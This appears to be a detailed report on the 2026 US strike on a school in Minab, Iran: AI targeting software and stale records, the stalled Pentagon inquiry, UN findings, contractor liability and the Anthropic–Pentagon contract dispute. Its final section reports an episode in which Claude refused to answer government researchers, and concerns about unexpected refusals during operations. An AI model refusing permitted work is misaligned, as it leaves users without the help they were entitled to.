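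Limiting the program's false matches is the harder design problem. Suppose it flags any target with a listed school, clinic or mosque within 100 metres, and one target in ten meets this test. A list of 1,000 targets would produce 100 flags, which would take 50 hours to review at half an hour each. Six or seven analysts could do that in a day. If the program searched within 500 metres, it might flag most targets in a city, and reviewers would start dismissing its flags as quickly as commanders reportedly dismissed the warnings about old data. A narrow search would have been enough at Minab if the missiles were aimed at the school building itself, as the DIA's label suggests.

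An enemy could abuse the system by listing fake schools at its missile sites, so a match should trigger a review rather than automatically remove the target. Reviewers could look for what satellite pictures showed at Minab, such as a separate entrance and children in the yard, which are much harder to fake for years than a map entry.

Such a check would miss places that nobody has listed, such as a new clinic or a house full of displaced families. It might make them less safe, because staff who had seen the program catch several schools could start treating every unflagged building as cleared. That would repeat the error that officials attribute to CENTCOM's use of Maven. The no-strike list has the same weakness. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that people working there knew the list was out of date.

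For the Minab school, though, the check would very probably have produced a match. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken the site off the list if they had identified it as a school. A flag labelled "primary school" would have been much harder to dismiss than one marking the record as old, because an officer who approved the strike could not later claim to have had no reason for doubt. But if the system let the officer dismiss the flag with one click, it might have done as little to save the children as the 2019 note did. A stronger safeguard would have been to keep the site off the strike list until a named person had looked at a recent picture, which would have shown a playground.

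## Who has answered for the Minab strike

Nobody has publicly answered for the Minab strike. In late September 2026 the United States had still not accepted responsibility, according to Bloomberg's investigation, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). By late November, nine months after the strike, nobody had announced any punishment or any payment to a family. Yet officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American.

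### The general's report and the command that kept it

The US military normally assesses a strike in three phases. In the first two, staff establish basics such as whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. The DIA, which usually does this review, had reportedly labelled the school a military target.

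Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that staff finished the first two phases within a week and that the results pointed to the United States. Nobody had ordered the third phase by early July. Cohen's three sources, who spoke to CNN anonymously, called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

In March, CENTCOM's Admiral Cooper ordered a separate investigation. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside his command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April. That version went to CENTCOM, which had carried out the strike, and CENTCOM kept it.

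This is partly ordinary procedure, since the commander who orders an American military inquiry usually decides whether to approve its findings. But it limits what an outside investigator can achieve. The general was free to reach conclusions but needed CENTCOM's permission to publish them.

Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. He also used the word "correlated" about the strike, but accounts of what he conceded differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that he said the inquiry had correlated the strike with an American missile. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that he said the inquiry had linked it only to American strikes on military sites nearby, a much weaker admission.

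On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for several months. In mid-October, 33 weeks after the strike, a Pentagon official still called the investigation ongoing. In 1988, the Pentagon published its findings on the Iran Air shootdown within seven weeks of the incident.

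### The reasons given for the delay

An American official gave CNN two reasons. The first was that the general's inquiry was meant to replace the missing third phase, because the Pentagon wanted investigators with no ties to any agency that had a role in the strike. This concern has some merit, since the DIA would have been reviewing what may have been its own mistake. But the DIA had already taken part in the earlier phases, and one of CNN's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time, with the DIA's serving as evidence in the general's.

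The official's second reason was that the failures went back years and involved several layers, so CENTCOM had to examine them further after April. This is also believable, since an investigator would have to trace the school's database entry through at least a decade and more than one agency. But the need for further work would better explain a late final report than why Congress could not see the April version.

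One of CNN's sources described the Pentagon as being in "damage control" and said senior leaders did not want a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. After CNN reported the assessment, Hegseth and the White House were furious with the agency's leaders, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, was later fired. The firing is documented, but the explanation for why no review of the Minab strike was ordered rests on an anonymous source's interpretation of the leaders' motives.

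By October, the press had reported a purely political reason for delaying the Minab report. Advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon personnel that they planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to anonymous sources cited by The Straits Times. The sources added that nobody had made a final decision on timing.

Trump's statements have changed several times. Anzalone recounts that he first blamed Iran without giving evidence, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk missiles, which it is not known to possess. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and cited an investigation. In July he told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In the same interview he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been to blame, but also suggested, again without evidence, that pictures of American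 missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Asked whether he would release the findings, he said he would have to speak to the generals.

The June and July statements are hard to reconcile. If an investigation had established that nobody meant to hit a school, it had already explained much of what happened.

### Letters, a hearing and a clause in the defence bill

Most of the pressure from Congress has come in letters from Democrats. In July about two dozen senators asked Hegseth and Cooper for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike. On 24 July, Kaine sent Hegseth seven questions, with answers due by 14 August. Several were about the inquiry, including who else had to approve the report and what criteria they were using. These questions are useful because a report can stay in review indefinitely if outsiders don't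 know who has yet to approve it. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again about civilian deaths in Iran.

Unlike a letter, a subpoena from a congressional committee can compel an answer. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, so the Democrats who signed the letters could not issue one on their own. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, also expressed concern, saying in October that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

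In testimony to Congress on AI targeting on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Only the Pentagon's records can show whether a hurried approval went wrong at Minab, though outside experts can explain how that happens.

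The most promising measure is a clause that Representative Sara Jacobs introduced in the House's annual defence bill. It would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft has similar language that also covers other investigations of civilian harm. In October, negotiators were still working on a joint text.

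The House clause's 30-day deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. An official who wanted to withhold the report could keep calling it unfinished, as officials did for months after others had called it nearly done. Requiring the Pentagon to hand over whatever version exists on a fixed date would prevent this delay. The clause also sends the report to a committee without requiring its publication.

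### How secrecy limits what others can learn

Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviewing service members, and that only a handful of officers could see it. They said some of this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. More generally, they said, the Pentagon and CENTCOM were using classification powers normally reserved for highly sensitive information to restrict even basic details that the services had once shared freely.

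Some secrecy is justified, because a full report might reveal how the United States watches Iranian bases or which weaknesses in its database an enemy could exploit. It could also expose junior analysts to reprisals. But investigators can black out names, sources and technical details and still disclose the role of whoever reviewed the entry, when they reviewed it, and what they saw on the screen.

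Secrecy affects Congress, courts and families in different ways:

- Members of Congress can read classified documents, but only if the executive branch hands them over. If it does, members still cannot discuss the classified parts in public. That is why the senators asked specifically for an unclassified account.
- A court can order disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified records, and judges tend to defer to officials about what is dangerous to release. In a damages suit the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege.
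- Families in Minab have no part in the American inquiry. They cannot question a witness or challenge a finding, and they will see only what the Pentagon chooses to publish.

In November, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, with some lawsuits filed and others still being registered. The claim comes from *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays Iranian state television, so it needs confirmation from court records. Any judge who hears such a case will need evidence about the target file, which the Pentagon holds.

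Control of the file also affects how far readers can trust the leaks. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said they faced limits on what they could share, so readers cannot tell whether they stressed over-reliance on AI because it is prominent in the report or because it was the part they felt free to discuss.

### The UN fact-finding mission

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran has conducted the fullest official inquiry outside the United States. The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, and Sara Hossain chairs it. Its report, dated 14 September 2026 and published on 17 September, accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters, which makes it harder to dismiss the mission as speaking for Tehran. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a debate on the report for 21 September.

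The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran explained in its 2025 report that it uses the standard of proof common to UN investigations, "reasonable grounds to believe". Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a test with the same wording when they issue an arrest warrant. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard.

By that standard, the mission found that the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It found no evidence of military use of the school and considered the building clearly identifiable as civilian. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, rejecting the idea that the missiles had missed something next door, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

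The mission concluded that the United States had acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness", meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead anyway. This is a more serious finding than carelessness in failing to verify the target.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters article, reports that the mission thought the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The American officials who have described the Pentagon's inquiry have instead spoken of an old label on a fixed building. Both accounts could be true if somebody added a fresh report about a commander to an old file, but nobody has publicly said that this happened.

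The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, another town in southern Iran. It found grounds to believe that the weapons were PrSMs, ground-launched ballistic missiles used by the US Army. The strike also damaged nearby homes and a school. Anzalone reports 22 killed, including five children, whereas Reuters reports 22 killed or injured. CENTCOM had said in March that American forces did not strike Lamerd that day. Responsibility for the Lamerd strike is therefore disputed, whereas the Pentagon's own preliminary review had found that American forces were probably to blame for the Minab strike.

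Washington has barely engaged with the mission. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote three times and got no reply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. When Bloomberg asked about the strike, a senior administration official said that "the United States does not target civilians". The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the United States had already disengaged from the Council over what it calls anti-Israel bias, so its seat was empty when the Council held an urgent debate on the school in March.

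Lawyers have also criticized the report's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) finds the mission's legal analysis weak but praises its painstaking record of Iranian abuses. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

Two parts of the finding look vulnerable. One is the word "indiscriminate". The usual example is an army that shells a town without aiming at any particular military target, but the mission found that the missiles hit the building the Americans had aimed at. It is a stretch to use the same term for a precise strike based on a false belief, though one can argue that attackers who never checked a building's use did not direct their fire at a military objective.

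Recklessness depends on what people knew. The best public evidence is CNN's account that commanders overrode warnings that records were out of date. That shows awareness of some risk, but not how large anyone thought the risk was for this building, and the mission had no American files to check. The United States could have supplied them but stayed silent, so the mission had to infer the answer. Even if the inference is sound, it concerns the United States as a whole, and a court trying an individual would need evidence of what that person knew.

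The finding has no direct legal effect. AP notes that the report is not binding, and the Singapore broadcaster CNA reports in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. A prosecutor or court can still use the finding.

### The office that might have investigated

The Pentagon once had specialists in this kind of failure. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Biden administration built up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Before an attack, its staff could map where civilians lived and worked, estimate how many might be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Afterwards, they could help establish who had died and why.

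Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut a number of teams by about 90%, to a total of fewer than 20 people, with one left at CENTCOM. The programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, fell from 40 staff to nine in early 2025 and has hired nobody since, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, citing The Intercept. If all these counts are right, fewer than ten people are left in the rest of the armed forces, outside the Center and CENTCOM.

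No one from the programme reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the programme's staff out of planning and operations. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. Reviewers given time to map the civilian surroundings should have found the school, which had its own website (Los Angeles Times).

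The remaining staff at the centre say they are not allowed to investigate incidents like Minab. Wes Bryant, who used to run the centre's assessments of civilian harm, said that Hegseth's team had kept "a thread of the program", mostly so it could claim to be following the law. Bryant is a critic and no longer works there, but the staff's account is consistent with his.

There is little evidence for The New Republic's headline claim that Hegseth replaced the office with AI. A defence official told reporters that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but the official was defending the cuts, and the remark doesn't show that anyone planned to replace the office with Maven. The defence is also unconvincing, because Maven can display a list of protected sites before a strike but cannot interview survivors or ask a colonel why he dismissed a warning.

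CENTCOM says it still takes civilian harm seriously. In October it hosted a symposium in Tampa where technical experts and foreign allies discussed ways to reduce it, and a spokesman said the command held such meetings periodically.

### Kunduz and Kabul

The Pentagon's response to two earlier American errors gives some idea of what it can do when it chooses to. No one has reported that AI picked the target in either case.

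On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The plane's sensors pointed them to an empty field, and they picked out the hospital because it roughly matched a spoken description. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list. MSF staff telephoned American officers while the plane was still firing.

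On 29 August 2021, drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, convinced that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had loaded held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family. Three days later, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon retracted that account only after The New York Times published a detailed investigation.

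| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10, including 7 children | At least 157, including 123 children |
| First public admission | Within three days | After 19 days | None by late September |
| What the military published | A redacted report of about 3,000 pages, after seven months | A briefing after two months; redacted documents in 2023, after a newspaper sued | No report by mid-October |
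| Discipline | 16 people, including a general; no criminal charges | Nobody | None announced |
| Money | $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury, plus $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital | Payments offered, amount not published | None announced |

The penalties for Kunduz were administrative, ranging from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command. Investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but CENTCOM said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF considered the punishments far too light and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place. Still, MSF could read most of the evidence and say exactly what it objected to.

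After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted a recommendation to discipline nobody. The outcome differed from Kunduz probably less because of the number of dead than because of how the mistakes were spread among the people involved. Investigators could point to particular people at Kunduz who had ignored particular rules, whereas in Kabul they described a group who had each acted more or less reasonably on a shared wrong belief.

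The Minab strike has features of both Kabul and Kunduz. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe an accumulation of small errors and missed opportunities, which sounds like Kabul and would make it easy to conclude that nobody deserves punishment. But if CNN's sources are right, identifiable senior officers also approved targets despite warnings that the records were old, which is closer to Kunduz. Those approvals are the part of the inquiry most likely to lead to discipline, and the part senior officers have most reason to keep quiet.

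Austin's decision not to punish anyone was easier to defend in 2021 because the Pentagon was promising to reform itself. The main result of that promise was the civilian harm programme, and Hegseth has since cut most of it. Ahmadi's relatives have seen no one punished and little lasting reform.

Someone may have faced consequences for the Minab strike even though none have been announced. Commanders can reprimand a subordinate privately, and the military often keeps such letters confidential, in which case the families would not learn of them.

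At the Kunduz rate, payments for 157 deaths would total $942,000, less than the usual price of a single Tomahawk, so cost is unlikely to be what is delaying compensation. But even an ex gratia payment would require the US government to acknowledge that its forces killed these people, and the Pentagon can postpone that while it says the investigation is open. Paying families in Iran is also difficult because the two countries have no diplomatic relations and American sanctions restrict transfers. The families of the Iranian passengers on flight 655 waited almost eight years for the two governments to settle.

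## What contractors can be made to answer for

A victim's family that gets no answer from the Pentagon might sue the company that made the targeting software. Companies lack the government's immunity from suit, and many could afford to pay damages. But American courts have given military contractors some defences, and the government can intervene in a private lawsuit to keep evidence out. In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection for what they do in war zones, and in June it ruled out the type of claim that foreign victims of abuse had been bringing against them.

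### The government contractor defence

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea during a training exercise, and one of its pilots, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outward.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a contractor should not have to pay for a design choice the government made. The Federal Tort Claims Act keeps the government immune when officials exercise discretion, which includes choosing a helicopter's design. If manufacturers had to pay for such choices, they would raise their prices, and the government would bear the cost after all. A contractor therefore escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three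 conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Without the third condition, a manufacturer that discovered a danger would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Justice Clarence Thomas set out the limits of this defence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). It generally does not cover a stock model or a feature that the specifications did not mention. In 1988 the Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can meet both requirements, so the contract does not excuse leaving the feature out.

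### Contractors in combat

Some lower courts protected contractors much more broadly. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad, sued two companies that had supplied interpreters and interrogators. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them two to one. It relied on the combatant activities exception, under which the families of Iran Air flight 655 victims had already lost their case.

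The exception's wording protects only the government, but the majority thought the exception showed that Congress wanted to keep tort law off the battlefield. The majority ruled that nobody could sue a contractor for what it did while integrated into combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had broken the military's rules. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because nobody claimed that the government had ordered or authorised the abuse.

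The Supreme Court sided with Garland's reasoning 17 years later, in *Hencely*. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the company Fluor built a bomb at Bagram, then the largest American base in Afghanistan, using tools he did not need for his job. Fluor should have escorted him, but he walked around unnoticed for nearly an hour. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him, the operative set off the bomb, killing five people and leaving Hencely permanently disabled. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule from *Saleh* and rejected Hencely's negligence claims.

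The Supreme Court voted six to three to revive the claims. Thomas wrote that even if the federal interest in combat could displace state law, it would do so only where a lawsuit in effect challenged the military's own conduct or decision. Hencely accused Fluor of disobeying the military, so his claims did not conflict with any military decision.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the officers who had let a former Taliban member onto the base, and that a jury would end up judging those officers. His concern applies even more to targeting software, because an officer normally makes the final decision to attack.

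### The verdict against CACI

CACI, which supplied interrogators at Abu Ghraib, faced a separate suit in Virginia from 2008. In 2024 a jury found it liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel treatment. According to Just Security, the jury awarded each of three Iraqi plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict two to one in March 2026.

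By then the plaintiffs had claims left only under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in federal court over violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new kinds of claim under the statute. That left, at most, three kinds familiar to eighteenth-century lawyers: piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

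The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs could in theory sue again on another basis. But the abuse happened more than 20 years ago, and time limits would probably bar a new suit. The judges did not find that the jury had been wrong about CACI. Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the plaintiffs, told the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represented them, that the most important part of the case was that a jury had believed them.

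The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cisco* limits a family bombed abroad to ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product, but its ruling in *Hencely* makes such claims easier to bring against a contractor in a war zone.

### Secret evidence and political questions

A family with a valid claim may still be unable to prove it, because the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. The privilege took its modern form in a case about a military air crash. In October 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government.

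The widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The government refused to show it even to the trial judge, so he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that to withhold evidence as a military secret, the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge must then decide whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not insist on reading the document if that danger is clear enough. The widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded.

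When the report became public decades later, it contained almost nothing about the secret equipment but a good deal about poor maintenance, including missing heat shields that might have prevented the engine fire. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because the government might have meant to protect details of the bomber itself. That is possible, but nobody outside the Air Force could test the claim in 1953, when the government was protecting itself from a negligence suit.

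The state secrets privilege can also end a suit between private parties. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary. Five men accused the company of planning the flights that took them to torture under a CIA programme. The US government, which they had not sued, intervened and claimed the privilege. The judges concluded, by six votes to five, that the company could not defend itself without a serious risk of disclosing secrets.

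Under the political question doctrine, judges leave certain decisions to Congress and the president. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and a policeman related to him. Their family asked a court to declare the strike unlawful. The D.C. Circuit refused in 2017, holding that judges may not second-guess the executive's choice of a military target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, called congressional oversight "a joke" in a separate opinion.

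### A lawsuit over a stale record

Suppose a missile destroys a house in a country where American forces are fighting and kills six members of a family. The house had stopped being a barracks nine years before the strike, but a military database still listed it as one, with a warning that the entry needed review. The targeting software copied the entry onto its map but left out the warning. An officer saw a barracks on the map and approved the strike. The surviving daughter sues the American company that made the software, arguing that a competent designer would have shown the warning.

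A plaintiff suing a contractor over a death must first find out that there was a warning. A federal court will order the company to hand over documents only after she has described a plausible case, and the relevant facts are in a military file. She would probably need a leak or a published investigation to write her complaint. Most states also allow only two or three years to sue over a death, and officials can keep an investigation open for much of that time.

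The company would next argue that combat immunity protects it. Under *Saleh* it would very likely have won. After *Hencely* the court would have to ask who decided to leave out the warning, and the company could not win just because the strike took place in a war. But it could still cite the Ninth Circuit's 1992 ruling for the makers of the Vincennes's combat system. That case concerned people harmed by American force, like this family, whereas *Hencely* concerned an American soldier on his own side's base. The daughter would answer that *Hencely* requires her claim to conflict with a real military decision, and she has the stronger argument if nobody in the military chose to omit the warning.

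The company would then turn to the *Boyle* defence. The result depends mostly on how the warning went missing:

| What happened | Likely result under *Boyle* |
|---|---|
| Officers asked for a map without warnings after the company had explained the danger | The defence succeeds |
| The contract required the software to display database entries but did not mention warnings, and the company chose what to show | The defence fails, as with the air conditioner |
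| The approved version showed warnings, but a later update removed them by accident | The defence fails, because the software no longer conformed |
| Officials tested a version without warnings and accepted it | Uncertain, because they may never have considered the point |

Frequent updates make the defence harder to prove. A helicopter hatch stays the same for years, and the manufacturer can produce the drawing that officials approved. If a company updates its software every two weeks and officials last examined the map display 34 weeks before the strike, the company has issued 17 new versions by the day of the strike. The company would have to show that the version in use that day still matched what officials had approved.

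The approval also has to be a real decision. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the deaths of five Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that the government does not exercise its discretion by rubber-stamping a contractor's design. An official who clicks "accept" on a list of 60 software changes may be doing much the same. But if the company reported the missing warnings and the military knowingly kept using the software, a court could treat that as approval.

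Company engineers who work beside the users can help either side in a lawsuit. If they notice that analysts assume an entry without a warning is current, the company knows of a danger and must tell the government or lose the defence. But the officers beside them may already know as much, in which case there is nothing to warn them about. If a major asks an engineer to remove the warnings because they clutter the screen, the company can say that it did what the military asked, but it can't say that if the engineer removes them on his own initiative. There may be no written record of such a conversation, so the outcome could depend on what two people remember.

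On balance, updates and embedded engineers weaken the *Boyle* defence, because they move design choices from a specification that officials signed into the company's daily work. A company can restore much of the defence by keeping good records of who asked for each change. The defence is also weaker if the company sells essentially the same platform to many customers. Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army in 2016 by arguing that the Army had to consider commercially available software, such as Palantir's, before paying for a custom system. That argument would be awkward to combine with a claim that the government had specified the product's design.

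Even if the *Boyle* defence fails, the company will argue that the officer caused the deaths by not asking for a recent picture. That argument raises the political question doctrine again. In *Taylor v. Kellogg Brown & Root* (2011), the Fourth Circuit dismissed an injured Marine's suit because the contractor blamed other Marines, and the court could not assess that defence without judging those Marines' decisions. The daughter would do better in a state where a defendant who is partly at fault can owe the full damages, because a jury there might not need to decide how much the officer was to blame.

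Secrecy is probably the hardest barrier. The software's general appearance is sometimes public. Lyngaas describes a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, in which the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrated Maven. But the daughter needs to know what the officer saw on a particular day, and the company needs the target file to show that he had other evidence. If the government claims the state secrets privilege over both, a judge may well dismiss the case without deciding whether the design was defective.

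Her chances are therefore still poor, though better than they were before April 2026. They would improve most if the Pentagon published an investigation that described the missing warning. A verdict might also cost the company less than the amount awarded. Federal law lets the Pentagon promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, and CACI had asked the courts to make the government reimburse it for any judgment. Contractors can also charge more, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that they would reconsider their pricing after *Hencely*. Taxpayers might then pay much of the award, but a company would still have to explain its design in court, which none of the makers of the Vincennes's system had to do.

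### Palantir's division of responsibility

After Minab, Palantir denied responsibility for the military's data and for finding flaws in it. But the software's job is to display information, so the denial leaves open who answers for what the software could have shown about a database entry, such as its age or an existing warning. A contract could assign these responsibilities before an accident.

The checking tools that Palantir reportedly built afterwards would be of limited use in court. Federal rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove that an earlier product was defective, so that companies don't put off improvements for fear of lawsuits. A plaintiff could still cite the tools if the company claimed that such a check had been impossible. The tools matter more for future strikes. Once the company offers a check for stale intelligence, the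 contract should state whether the military has bought it, who must run it, and what happens when it flags a problem.

The contract could also require the software to carry over every warning from a source database, show the date of the newest picture, and keep a log of what each user saw. These terms would cost little compared with a missile campaign, and they would make it much harder to dispute who had approved what. But only the Pentagon or the company could enforce them, because a bereaved family is not a party to the contract. The Pentagon could also waive a breach without telling anyone.

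By November 2026 Palantir was emphasising civilian protection. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connected this change with the challenge the company faced in a divided Washington. The change may be sincere as well as convenient, but the more a company promotes its software as a protection for civilians, the harder it is to blame officers for assuming that the software checks for schools.

### Google and Microsoft withdraw

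Other companies have tried to control their products' use by withdrawing them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and some resigned. Google left the project and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Other contractors took over the work on Maven, so Google's exit had little effect on what the military could do.

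In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and its partners had reported that the Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's servers to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians and its own review supported parts of the reporting. It could cut off the services because they ran on its computers, but it relied on journalists to discover the problem because it does not read its customers' files. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data elsewhere.

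### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to restrict certain uses while remaining a supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

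The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

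Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The order gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch, so American forces still had Claude when they went to war with Iran the next day.

The Pentagon gave several reasons. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-war. He also said Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If they did propose that, a commander would understandably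 object.

Other parts of the memo were much weaker. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see what users typed. The Pentagon and cloud providers also tested each new version before approving it. The limits were only contractual promises, and the company had no technical means to enforce them.

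Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and it won in one and lost in the other:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the company have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
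| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts, by two votes to one |

The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). That difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, since both considered essentially the same events.

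The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned about limits inside the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, which needs no remote switch. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin had described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The worry is legitimate because an unexpected refusal during an attack would be dangerous, but it applies to every model trained to refuse anything, and testing would catch many such refusals.

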